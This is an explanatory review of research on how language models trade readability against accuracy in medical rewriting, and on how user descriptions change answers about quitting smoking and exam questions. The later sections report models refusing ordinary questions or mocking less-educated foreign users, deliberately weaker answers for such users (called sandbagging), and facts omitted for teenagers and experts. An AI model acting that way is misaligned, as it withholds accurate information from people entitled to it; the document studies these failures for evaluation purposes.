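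The faulty version is easier to read than the original note, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.9 instead of 6.0, but an accurate version can be easier still. "She started to cough a lot about two weeks ago. Nothing comes up when she coughs" keeps every fact and scores 2.3.

### Health questions at a requested grade

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 533 common health questions, each with a reference answer reviewed by health professionals. They told four openly available models to answer at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15 (college level). The answers generally became harder to read as the requested grade rose, with rank correlations of about 0.34 to 0.57, but they were easier than requested, especially at the higher grades.

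To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4.1 turn each reference answer into a multiple-choice question. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then read the answer being tested and tried to pick the correct option. The researchers revised questions that GPT-4o mini could solve from its own knowledge, so a correct choice should mean that the tested answer contained the necessary information.

The researchers used only one target for this part, grade 6 with no medical jargon, so we can't tell from the scores how accuracy changes with the requested grade. But they also report scores for three small models that weren't asked for plain language. The table gives the percentage of all 533 questions that two of these models answered correctly. The last column is for versions the researchers trained to write plainly.

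| Model | No request | Request for grade 6 | Trained to write plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.6 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 77.7 | 71.1 |

With the request, Qwen's score fell by ten points, Llama's did not fall, and that of BioMistral, which has extra training on medical text, rose by about three. One likely reason is that Qwen simplified far more than it had to. Its answers averaged between reading grades 3.6 and 5.0 across the four kinds of question in the set, while Llama's averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Training brought Qwen closer to grade 6, and it regained half of the points it had lost.

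Qiu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Their training method would tend to produce that result, because it rewarded a model for writing at a grade 6 reading level and avoiding medical terms, and penalized trivial answers, but did not score accuracy. When asked about cholesterol drugs, one trained model named statins but covered several other classes of drug in one vague sentence.

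The conflict seems avoidable with stronger models, at least at this level of detail. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 84 per cent while writing at grades 3 to 5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83 per cent at grades 8 to 9.

This test is best at detecting omissions. GPT-4o mini may also choose wrongly because the answer is too vague or false, but the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also misses false statements about anything the question doesn't test. For example, an answer could name the right drug but give the wrong dose and still get full marks.

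### A limit of the model or of its training

A model that misses the requested grade may be incapable of writing at that level, or it may just not have been trained to follow such requests. Tran and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. At first, the reading level of its output hardly changed with the requested grade. They then trained it on texts labelled with their reading level and called the result MedReadCtrl. On three sets of medical texts, MedReadCtrl missed the requested grade by an average of 2.0 grades, compared with 2.4 for the much larger GPT-4.

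The untrained model therefore failed mostly because it lacked training, which agrees with the results of Oh and colleagues. As in their study, the scoring formulas somewhat favour the trained model.

Tran and colleagues also had two medical experts, both co-authors, rate the accuracy of 30 passages at four requested grades. A score of 5 means fully accurate, and 3 means partly accurate with minor errors. These are the averages over the three sets of texts:

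| Requested grade | GPT-4 | MedReadCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.13 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 4.57 |
| 8 | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 4.58 | 4.70 |

Both models scored about 0.4 points lower on accuracy at grade 2 than at grade 11. This is more direct evidence than the multiple-choice scores that simplifying text makes it less accurate, because people with medical training rated the same passages at every grade. However, the sample was only 30 passages, and most ratings were still high.

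Experts can in principle detect all three kinds of loss, but these two were lenient about omissions. One passage described an X-ray of the spinal cord taken after contrast medium was injected into the space around it. MedReadCtrl's version for grade 2 was "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside." The experts gave it full marks for accuracy and for consistency with the original, although it left out both the X-ray and the injection. A patient about to have the procedure might have given it a lower score.

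Requests for harder text can also introduce errors. One doctor's note said only that the doctor would see the patient again in three months. At grade 11, MedReadCtrl added that the visit was to "determine any necessary adjustments to your treatment plan". An expert commented that the addition was presumably accurate, but the note did not contain it. GPT-4 wrote "I will check back in three months" at all four grades. An expert objected that this could mean a phone call, an ambiguity that did not depend on the requested grade.

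### Keeping the terms or replacing them

In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) studied how models reword a text when the prompt specifies a general reader instead of a grade level. They asked two mid-sized open models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, to rewrite medical abstracts for a layperson with a basic high school education, working sentence by sentence and without summarising. They then compared the results with versions by human experts.

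Mistral and Qwen both mainly replaced jargon with plainer terms, according to the labels they attached to their own changes. Mistral also tended to keep the original wording or drop minor details, while Qwen more often added explanations or used more general terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, vocabulary overlap with the original abstract was 0.65 for Mistral, 0.58 for the human experts and 0.43 for Qwen.

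Qwen's bolder rewording did little to make the text easier to read. Its text averaged grade 11.5 by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, compared with 11.8 for Mistral and 12.7 for the human experts. The human versions were by far the easiest by the Dale-Chall formula, which relies on a list of familiar words, scoring 9.4 compared with more than 12 for both models.

Githinji and colleagues measured fidelity mostly with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Mistral scored 0.91, the same as the human experts, and Qwen scored 0.89. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that Qwen risks losing meaning.

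BERTScore measures similarity and doesn't distinguish an omitted fact from a vague or false one. If a rewrite is scored against the original abstract, an unchanged copy would get a perfect score. A true and helpful explanation can lower the score because it adds words that aren't in the abstract, while changing "increased" to "decreased" may barely affect it because almost everything else stays the same.

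Some of the losses were also deliberate. Githinji and colleagues had told the models to remove confidence intervals and p-values, which express the statistical uncertainty of a result, and to prefer general terms where a layperson would not need the specific one. Following these instructions would omit some facts and make others less precise. Qwen also returned usable output less often than Mistral. In one of its two settings, it completed only 59 per cent of the abstracts, compared with 81 per cent for Mistral, so the averages cover different abstracts.

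### Faithful summaries that are harder to read

The studies so far made text easier to read and checked whether accuracy suffered. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) instead made summaries more faithful and measured how hard they became to read. They generated 500 artificial records like those a menstrual-health app might hold, with entries such as cycle day, sleep and heart rate. Three models, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 14B and the small Phi-4-mini, summarised each record for the patient under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries.

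The first prompt had few restrictions. The second added rules, such as keeping to the record and preserving its uncertainty. The third also supplied plain definitions of medical terms. The table shows averages over the three models, and the first three measures are percentages.

| Prompt | Unsupported claims | Overstated certainty | Omitted facts | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few restrictions | 24.2 | 29.7 | 22.0 | 8.6 |
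| Rules | 18.8 | 26.3 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Rules and definitions | 17.8 | 24.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |

The rules reduced unsupported claims by about a fifth and raised the reading level by two grades. Omissions fell only slightly on average and increased for Phi-4-mini.

Fidelity may not explain all of the added difficulty. In one example, GPT-4o's summary grew from 92 words under the first prompt to 191 under the third, and the longest version included a confidence score of 0.86 for the patient's data. This detail is faithful to the record, but few patients would need it. Ayadi and colleagues also point out that readability formulas penalise a medical term even when the text explains it, so the definitions may have made the summaries easier to understand than their grades suggest.

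Ayadi and colleagues measured different losses separately, which none of the automatic scores in the other studies does, but each of their measures has a weakness:

- A claim counts as unsupported if a language model trained to compare statements finds that the record does not imply it. This detects false statements, but also harmless additions.
- Overstated certainty is the share of uncertain claims without a word such as "may" or "likely". It detects one way of making a cautious statement false, but the rules told the models to be cautious, so part of the improvement may be extra hedging words.
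- A fact counts as omitted if the summary does not imply the entry in the record. A blurred fact can fail this test, and so can a correct paraphrase.

No clinician checked these scores. The average number of uncertain claims per summary rose from 1.2 with the first prompt to 2.7 with the third, so a patient may have read more overstated claims in total, even though the share of claims that were overstated fell.

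### Checking a text before accepting it

If a prompt alone doesn't produce text that is both plain and faithful, a program can check each draft and send it back for revision. This works very well for reaching a target reading level. Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, built such a system for questions about diabetes. It retrieves passages from trusted sources, has GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and asks for up to three revisions if the text is above grade 6. Of 30 answers, 29 met the target.

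However, the loop tests only readability. Kafle and colleagues asked ten people how trustworthy the answers seemed, and the average rating was 4.0 out of 5. But readers who need a plain explanation are poorly equipped to notice a missing or altered fact.

Some of the system's listed word substitutions also make the text less precise. It replaces "glycated haemoglobin", which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months, with "blood sugar test", which could also mean a finger-prick reading. It replaces "prevent" with "stop", which could make a drug that prevents nerve damage sound like one that halts damage already under way.

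Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, added a test of content, though for general reading passages and not medical ones. Their program accepts an edit only if it brings the text closer to the target level and keeps enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords:

fidelity = 0.45 × (share of names kept) + 0.35 × (share of numbers kept) + 0.20 × (share of keywords kept)

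Single prompts reached the target level in 21 to 32 per cent of cases, while the loop reached it in 92.5 to 98.8 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the single prompts were used to write new passages and the loop was used to edit existing ones. Fidelity averaged 0.92 to 0.93.

The minimum fidelity score was 0.72, or 0.85 for some edits. A text that kept every name and keyword but lost half its numbers would score 0.825 and pass the lower threshold, which is far too lax for a list of doses. The formula also detects only omissions. Zhou and colleagues note that a text could change "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" and still pass. In the note about the dry cough, the check might flag "a couple" in place of "2", but it would miss the change from "cough" to "throat" because the word "dry" is still there.

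A check for factual errors in rewritten text has to look both for facts missing from the rewrite and for claims the original doesn't support. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes such a check for medical replies that a model had rewritten to sound more empathetic. Two urologists separately reviewed the rewritten replies without seeing the results of the automatic check. They marked errors including 11 cases of speculation or inaccuracy and four of unnecessary advice, so rewriting only for tone can still change the content.

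Having a model check its own text seems to help less. Salvi and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own summaries, partly for faithfulness to the abstract. GPT-4o's summaries for medical experts scored 0.33 on an automatic measure of agreement with the abstract without this step, and 0.29 with it.

Correction by physicians produced better results in the same project but took much more labour. Raters gave a sample of the corrected lay summaries an average of 5.0 out of 5 for faithfulness. The lay summaries were the longest, averaging 271 words against 166 for the experts' versions, because they included definitions and background that an expert would not need.

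## The same question about quitting smoking from twelve users

Researchers in the medical text studies asked models for simpler writing, so some loss of detail was part of the request. A user who only mentions an age or a job hasn't asked the model to leave anything out. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models omit information anyway. They chose advice on quitting smoking because an expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, has set out which treatments work for adults, and because people of every age and occupation smoke.

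### Twelve descriptions and four questions

Yousefi and colleagues wrote twelve user descriptions, one for each combination of four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) and three levels of claimed knowledge (novice, informed and expert). Each is a sentence or two in the first person. The 40-year-old novice is an office manager with no medical background who has smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The 40-year-old expert is a lung doctor who knows the research on quitting but has smoked in secret for years. The other experts are a 16-year-old volunteer at a quit-smoking clinic, a 21-year-old pre-medical student and a retired pharmacist.

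Each prompt paired a description with one of four questions: how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces aren't approved methods, so a good answer should point to something that works. The descriptions stayed the same for every question, so a 68-year-old former postal worker also asked how to quit while pregnant.

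The researchers sent these prompts to six models in April and May 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. They repeated every prompt five times, then did the same again with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the operator of a chatbot places before the conversation. That makes

6 models × 12 users × 4 questions × 5 repeats × 2 conditions = 2,880 answers

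Yousefi and colleagues' baseline answers were generated without the system prompt but still with a user description, so the study has no answers to the question alone. It can therefore show that two users got different answers, but not which user's answer differed from the usual one. In an earlier study they cite, ChatGPT chatbots named prescription medicines in only 14 per cent of their answers to questions without a user description. That study used older systems and different questions, so its figure can't serve as the missing baseline.

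### Seven kinds of fact

A program scored the answers by searching for words and phrases that belong to seven categories:

- nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum
- prescription medicines
- behavioural therapy
- withdrawal symptoms
- health risks
- telephone quit lines
- stopping "cold turkey", which means all at once and without aids

An answer gets one point for each category it mentions, up to seven. "Patches, counselling and varenicline all help" would get three points, and so would "Patches, counselling and varenicline are all useless". A full page on how to take varenicline, a prescription medicine sold in the United States as Chantix, would get one point.

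The score is therefore a rough measure of selection and does not measure correctness. Yousefi and colleagues did not check the program's scores against human readers, and call such a check the most important next step.

The program also looked for ten phrases such as "talk to your doctor" and "tell a trusted adult". Yousefi and colleagues describe an answer with one of these phrases as sending the user to an authority instead of answering. That description is too harsh, because the program finds the phrase wherever it occurs. A complete answer that ends with "talk to your doctor about varenicline" counts as a referral, although anyone who wants varenicline has to see a doctor.

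### Medicines missing from answers to 16-year-olds

The answers differed most in how often they named a prescription medicine, usually varenicline or bupropion (Zyban). The table shows the percentage of answers that did so at each age, without the system prompt.

| Model | Age 16 | Age 21 | Age 40 | Age 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 70 | 78 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
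| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 78 | 90 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 37 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

All six models named the medicines least often to the 16-year-olds. The gap between the 16-year-olds and the age with the highest rate, calculated before rounding, ranged from 32 percentage points for Claude Haiku to 67 for GPT-5.5. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, since the models named the same medicines to adults.

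In both models, the description of the user changed which facts the answers included much more than how many. GPT-5.5 gave 16-year-olds 4.40 facts on average and 40-year-olds 5.08, and the prescription medicines account for 0.67 of that 0.68 difference. Claude Sonnet's total varied by only 0.30 between ages. It named the medicines to 16-year-olds about half as often as to adults, so its answers to them must have included more of the other facts.

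Some of this is medically sound. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved these drugs for adolescents who want to quit. The Task Force does not recommend them for that group because it found too little evidence to weigh benefits against harms, not because it concluded that they are harmful. Yousefi and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which varenicline, added to counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping, though this is only indirect evidence about cigarettes.

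A model can name an unsuitable drug without recommending it. For example, it could write, "Varenicline and bupropion help many adults quit, but they aren't approved for people your age, so start with counselling." A teenager can find the name Chantix online in seconds, probably without that warning. The scoring program would treat the model's sentence the same as a recommendation, so the 22 per cent for GPT-5.5 could be recommendations, cautions or both. The other 78 per cent of answers contained neither.

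If the models were following a rule about minors, their answers would change sharply between ages 16 and 21 and stay the same among adults. Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and Grok come close to that pattern. But Gemini 2.5 Pro named the medicines to 21-year-olds half as often as to 68-year-olds, even though the same guidance covers both ages.

The users' smoking histories might explain some of that. The 21-year-old novice started smoking at parties, while the 68-year-old novice has smoked for most of a lifetime and has a better reason to consider medication. The descriptions of the 16-year-olds are a bigger problem, because only the novice's mentions smoking. The informed 16-year-old has researched nicotine addiction for a class project, and the expert volunteers at the clinic. Both ask "How do I quit smoking?", but a model might reasonably treat the question as one of general interest. Yousefi and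 colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions differ in several ways at once and treat them as twelve scenarios, so they don't claim that age alone caused any difference.

The statistical tests compare answers with and without the system prompt, so they don't test the differences between users. A gap between 22 and 88 per cent, with 60 answers on each side, is far too large to be random variation between repeats. The smallest differences, such as the 0.17 facts by which Gemini 2.5 Flash's total varied with age, are less certain.

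GPT-5.5's figures may also not reflect what a teenager sees in ChatGPT today. The researchers used the models through the companies' interfaces for programmers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically moves anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 to a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections.

### Fewer facts for experts

Five of the six models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices, although people often worry that models simplify answers for users who seem to know little. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 facts and experts 2.74. The drop was 0.99 for Claude Haiku, 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.52 for Grok and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more, at 4.92 against 4.72.

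All six models also advised novices more often to see a doctor or talk to someone. Gemini 2.5 Flash used one of the referral phrases in 69 per cent of its answers to novices and 26 per cent of its answers to experts. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 61 and 9 per cent. Novices generally got more facts as well as more referrals, which would follow if the models treated experts as already knowing the basics, including where to get help.

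For example, when the pulmonologist asked how to quit smoking, Claude Sonnet wrote that healthcare providers who smoke often feel shame that becomes a barrier, and that clinical knowledge offers no protection. The answer contained two of the seven facts and was one of the shortest that the researchers collected without the system prompt. The 16-year-old novice got three facts, along with advice to talk to a trusted adult, a school nurse or a counsellor.

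The answer to the pulmonologist is defensible. A lung doctor who has smoked in secret for years already knows about nicotine patches and the other basics, but a remark about shame might tell them something new.

But the pulmonologist asked how to quit, and a remark about shame doesn't answer that. Yousefi and colleagues point out that someone can know that varenicline exists without ever having considered taking it. Omitting the basics is also riskier than including them. A real expert can quickly skip a sentence they don't need, while a user who has overstated their knowledge may not notice that anything is missing. This could apply to one of the study's four experts, a 16-year-old volunteer. A follow-up question might bring out the missing facts, but the study covers only first replies.

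Yousefi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet mentioned prescription medicines, health risks and quit lines less often to experts. However, it named prescription medicines in about 97 per cent of its answers at every adult age, experts included, and it named one to the pulmonologist. So only the answers to the 16-year-old expert can have left out the medicines often. The facts missing from answers to adult experts were mostly the health risks and the quit lines. A pulmonologist already knows the health risks. Leaving out the quit line is harder to defend, because a doctor who gives the number to patients may never have thought of calling it.

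Yousefi and colleagues considered whether experts were getting the same information in fewer, denser words. They doubt it, because Claude's answers to experts were about as long as its answers to novices. But length can't settle this, because Claude gets one point for nicotine replacement whether it writes "try patches" or explains how to combine a patch with gum. An answer of the same length could therefore contain more specialised information and still score lower.

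In the other models, length had little to do with the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more for experts than for novices (1,151 words against 1,093) but covered fewer of the seven facts. GPT-5.5 wrote 45 per cent more for experts but covered only 0.2 more facts. Finding out what the extra words contained would require reading the answers.

If the pattern is real, it is a reason to doubt the common advice that users should tell a chatbot about themselves to get a better answer. A pharmacist who does this may miss information that an anonymous user would get. The study can't confirm this because it didn't include an anonymous user.

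### A minimum set of facts

Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a fixed set of core medical facts that a model should give every user whenever they are relevant. The model may adapt its vocabulary, tone, examples and level of detail, and it may add facts for a particular reader, but it may not drop the core ones. The rule applies only across users who should get the same medical guidance, such as the pulmonologist and the office manager.

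Their system prompt turns this into instructions. Where relevant, every answer must name the approved forms of nicotine replacement, give the generic and brand names of the prescription medicines, and cover withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. The model must not omit drug names because the user seems young, shorten an answer because the user seems young or inexpert, or refer the user to an authority instead of answering. The exception is pregnant users, for whom the model must not recommend nicotine replacement or prescription medicines and should advise seeing a healthcare provider.

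In each cell of the table, the first figure is without the system prompt and the second is with it. The figures for facts are averages over the three questions that don't mention pregnancy, and the other columns cover all four.

| Model | Facts (of 7) | Medicines named to 16-year-olds, % | Answers with a referral, % | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 → 4.66 | 57 → 100 | 32 → 20 | 194 → 248 |
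| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 → 5.08 | 50 → 97 | 19 → 7 | 199 → 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 → 5.14 | 47 → 93 | 50 → 5 | 1,117 → 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 → 5.77 | 15 → 87 | 47 → 25 | 1,123 → 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 → 6.05 | 22 → 83 | 7 → 0 | 453 → 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 → 5.53 | 55 → 75 | 26 → 5 | 622 → 296 |

The differences between age groups almost disappeared. In every model, the rates at which the four groups saw a prescription medicine mentioned ended within 10 percentage points of each other. The gap between novices and experts was more persistent. Five models had given novices more facts, and the gap narrowed in only three of them.

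Some increase in fact scores was to be expected, because the system prompt lists five of the seven categories that the program counts. A model that followed the instructions would score at least five on most questions. The gains for Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 show that these models follow such instructions for all sorts of users, but not that their advice improved.

Gemini 2.5 Flash already covered close to five facts, and its small gain was not statistically significant. But it now used less than half as many words, so much of its original answer had added nothing to its score.

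Grok is the only model whose total fell, by an average of 0.61 facts per answer. Mentions of stopping cold turkey account for 0.52 of that drop, falling from 56 to 4 per cent of answers. This part is harmless, because the system prompt had told the models to avoid methods without good evidence. Mentions of health risks also fell, from 83 to 63 per cent, and this is a real loss because the prompt required them. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that Grok compressed its answers too much, since they shrank by half. Grok's answers also became more consistent between ages, so a prompt can make a model treat users more alike while giving all of them somewhat less information.

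The pregnancy question explains why Grok's result for 16-year-olds, 75 per cent, looks like the weakest. With the system prompt, Grok named the medicines in only 12 per cent of its answers to that question. Together with the rates for each age, this implies that it named them in all 180 of its answers to the other three questions.

Yousefi and colleagues say the models kept adapting to their users under the floor, citing the large differences in length and tone that remained between models. Those differences don't show that any one model adapts to its users. One of their examples is better evidence. With the system prompt, Claude Sonnet told the pulmonologist that it would be direct "since you know the literature". It then named varenicline, bupropion, and a patch combined with a short-acting form of nicotine as the first choices, and added that behavioural support brings a further benefit.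 This answer scored five instead of two, and still reads as if it was written for a doctor.

### A minimum that depends on age

The same system prompt had a more doubtful result for the 16-year-old novice. Claude Sonnet now listed patches, gum and lozenges as FDA-approved and wrote that varenicline and bupropion roughly double quit rates. The published excerpt doesn't mention age. If the full answer didn't either, the prompt replaced an omission with a statement that is true of adults but could lead a 16-year-old to think these drugs are approved and proven for teenagers.

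Yousefi and colleagues recognise this problem. They argue that a correct floor would name prescription medicines to adults and give minors guidance suited to their age, but they did not test one.

The developers' own rules also allow for age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, treat them neither with condescension nor as adults, and take extra care with topics such as dangerous substances. This could justify either leaving out varenicline or mentioning it with a warning. The October 2026 version is more general about other facts about a user, such as expertise. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should adjust to what it knows about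 the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. By that standard, a pulmonologist who asks how to quit should hear about ways to quit. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, also states what the company intends, and Anthropic uses it in training.

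The exception for pregnancy suggests how an exception for age might work. Without the system prompt, the models named prescription medicines in 62 to 90 per cent of their answers about pregnancy. Those figures include warnings, although Yousefi and colleagues write that the models recommended the medicines. With the system prompt, none of the answers the researchers checked by hand recommended a prescription medicine to a pregnant user.

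In response to the exception, Grok almost entirely stopped naming varenicline and bupropion and referred the user to a prenatal provider. The other five models generally named the drugs and advised against taking them during pregnancy. If an exception for minors said only "do not recommend", some models might leave the names out again. To prevent that, the instruction would have to ask for the names and the reason the medicines aren't a first choice at 16.

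## Test questions from users with more and less schooling

The study of advice on quitting smoking showed that models leave out facts for some users, but its scoring could not detect errors. Multiple-choice questions can detect them, because a model that picks a different letter has changed its answer rather than simplified its wording. The test is especially informative when the user only mentions their schooling and never asks for anything simpler.

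### Biographies in front of exam questions

Perez, Ringer and colleagues ran an early test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They put biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a test that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), accuracy dropped for the uneducated users. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, meaning that a model endorses misconceptions when the user seems unlikely to know better. The word now often refers to a model hiding its abilities during a safety test.

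Perez and colleagues did not report scores for the same questions without a biography, so the gap could mean worse answers for uneducated users or better ones for educated users. They also did not test any publicly available model. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) reported scores without a biography and tested publicly available models in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Study*.

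They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's small Llama 3 8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. In a system prompt, they told the model to give one of the answer choices and nothing else. The user's message was a short biography followed by the question, or just the question for the baseline.

The main experiment used four biographies. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD, and Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, says he "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, old cars and whittling. Alexei, from a Russian village, has had little schooling, writes broken English and also likes fishing and old cars.

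On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly below their baselines for the less educated users. The effect was weaker on SciQ. Claude's score clearly fell for both of the less educated users, Llama's fell only for Alexei, a drop that was significant only by a lenient statistical standard, and GPT-4's slight declines could have been due to chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call this pattern targeted underperformance.

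### The same biography with a different education

Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in much more than schooling, so the main experiment can't show which difference mattered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote two pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, in which only the level of education changed. One pair described an American and the other an Iranian. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

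| Model and test | Baseline | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
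| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Only Claude consistently did worse for the less educated user. The difference was about 2.5 points on both tests for the American user, but 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ for the Iranian user. GPT-4 stayed within two points of its baseline for every user.

Adding a user biography lowered Llama's SciQ score by 12 to 23 points whatever the user's education, and the score was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, Llama scored higher with a biography than without one. Something in these biographies other than the level of schooling strongly affected Llama.

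In another experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used six biographies of less educated men and women from the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 scored between 93.1 and 94.1 per cent on SciQ for these users, a small but significant drop from 96.2. The matched biographies produced no such drop, so the way these six were written may have caused it. Claude's scores also varied with traits other than education. On TruthfulQA, it scored 72.3 per cent for a female Iranian PhD student and 81.0 per cent for a female Chinese research assistant with a similar academic background.

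### Refusals and wrong answers

The scores above are percentages of all questions, so a refusal lowers them as much as a wrong answer does. But a user who gets a refusal knows the question is still open and can look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer may believe it.

Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61 per cent at baseline. Neither limited schooling nor being foreign had a large effect alone, as Claude refused 3.01 per cent of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77 per cent from educated foreigners.

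A rough calculation suggests that refusals account for more than half of the drop in Claude's score for these users. For the five biographies of less educated people from Iran or China in the paper's tables, Claude scored about 11 points below its baseline, averaged over both tests. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners rose by about 7 points. The comparison is only approximate because the refusal figure also includes Alexei, whose exact scores are not in the tables.

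GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse less educated users more often than they refused questions without a biography, although Llama refused less educated users slightly more often than educated ones. When either model scored below the no-biography baseline, it was mostly because it chose wrong answers rather than refusing.

Some of Claude's refusals are hard to defend. When asked a SciQ question about which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear" at baseline. But it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also refused to answer questions about subjects such as anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks for Iranian or Russian users with little schooling.

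Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent for educated users. Some of the mocking replies they print contain an answer. Asked what a chart with rectangles of different heights is called, Claude correctly replied "A bar graph, Alexei" but continued in insulting broken English.

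In other replies, Claude seems to have taken the biography as a persona to adopt, though the researchers meant it as a description of the user. When asked about amniotic eggs, it said that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair". Such refusals are weak evidence of how Claude treats uneducated users, because Claude was answering as if it were the user.

### Caricatures and older models

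Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their user biographies are caricatures and may have exaggerated the results. Few people mention their hobbies before asking an exam question. All three models tested date from 2023 or 2024, at least two generations before those in use in late 2026.

The effect has not always appeared, even in models of the same age. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 reasoning problems they had checked by hand for errors. Biographies of very educated and very uneducated users each lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, which was not significant. The models did 0.1 per cent better for the uneducated users.

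This null result conflicts less directly with the earlier findings than it seems to. The problems tested arithmetic, science and common sense, and weren't designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The models could also write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The one biography of an uneducated user that Vaugrante and colleagues print describes someone from Memphis, whereas Claude's largest losses in the earlier findings were with foreigners.

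Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, used more varied user descriptions and some newer models. They compared three Claude models' answers to users at different reading levels, such as "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors" and a professional researcher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of their five tests. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, and GPQA contains expert-level science questions.

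| Model and test | No description | Advanced reader | Beginning reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 40.2 | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, PubMedQA | 45.0 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PubMedQA | 53.2 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, GPQA | 31.2 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPQA | 36.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA | 54.7 | 53.8 | 48.5 |

The oldest model scored 9 points lower on PubMedQA for beginning readers, while the two newer models' scores hardly changed. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 6 points on GPQA. Many of the beginning readers were probably children, so this is an imperfect test of how models treat adults with little schooling.

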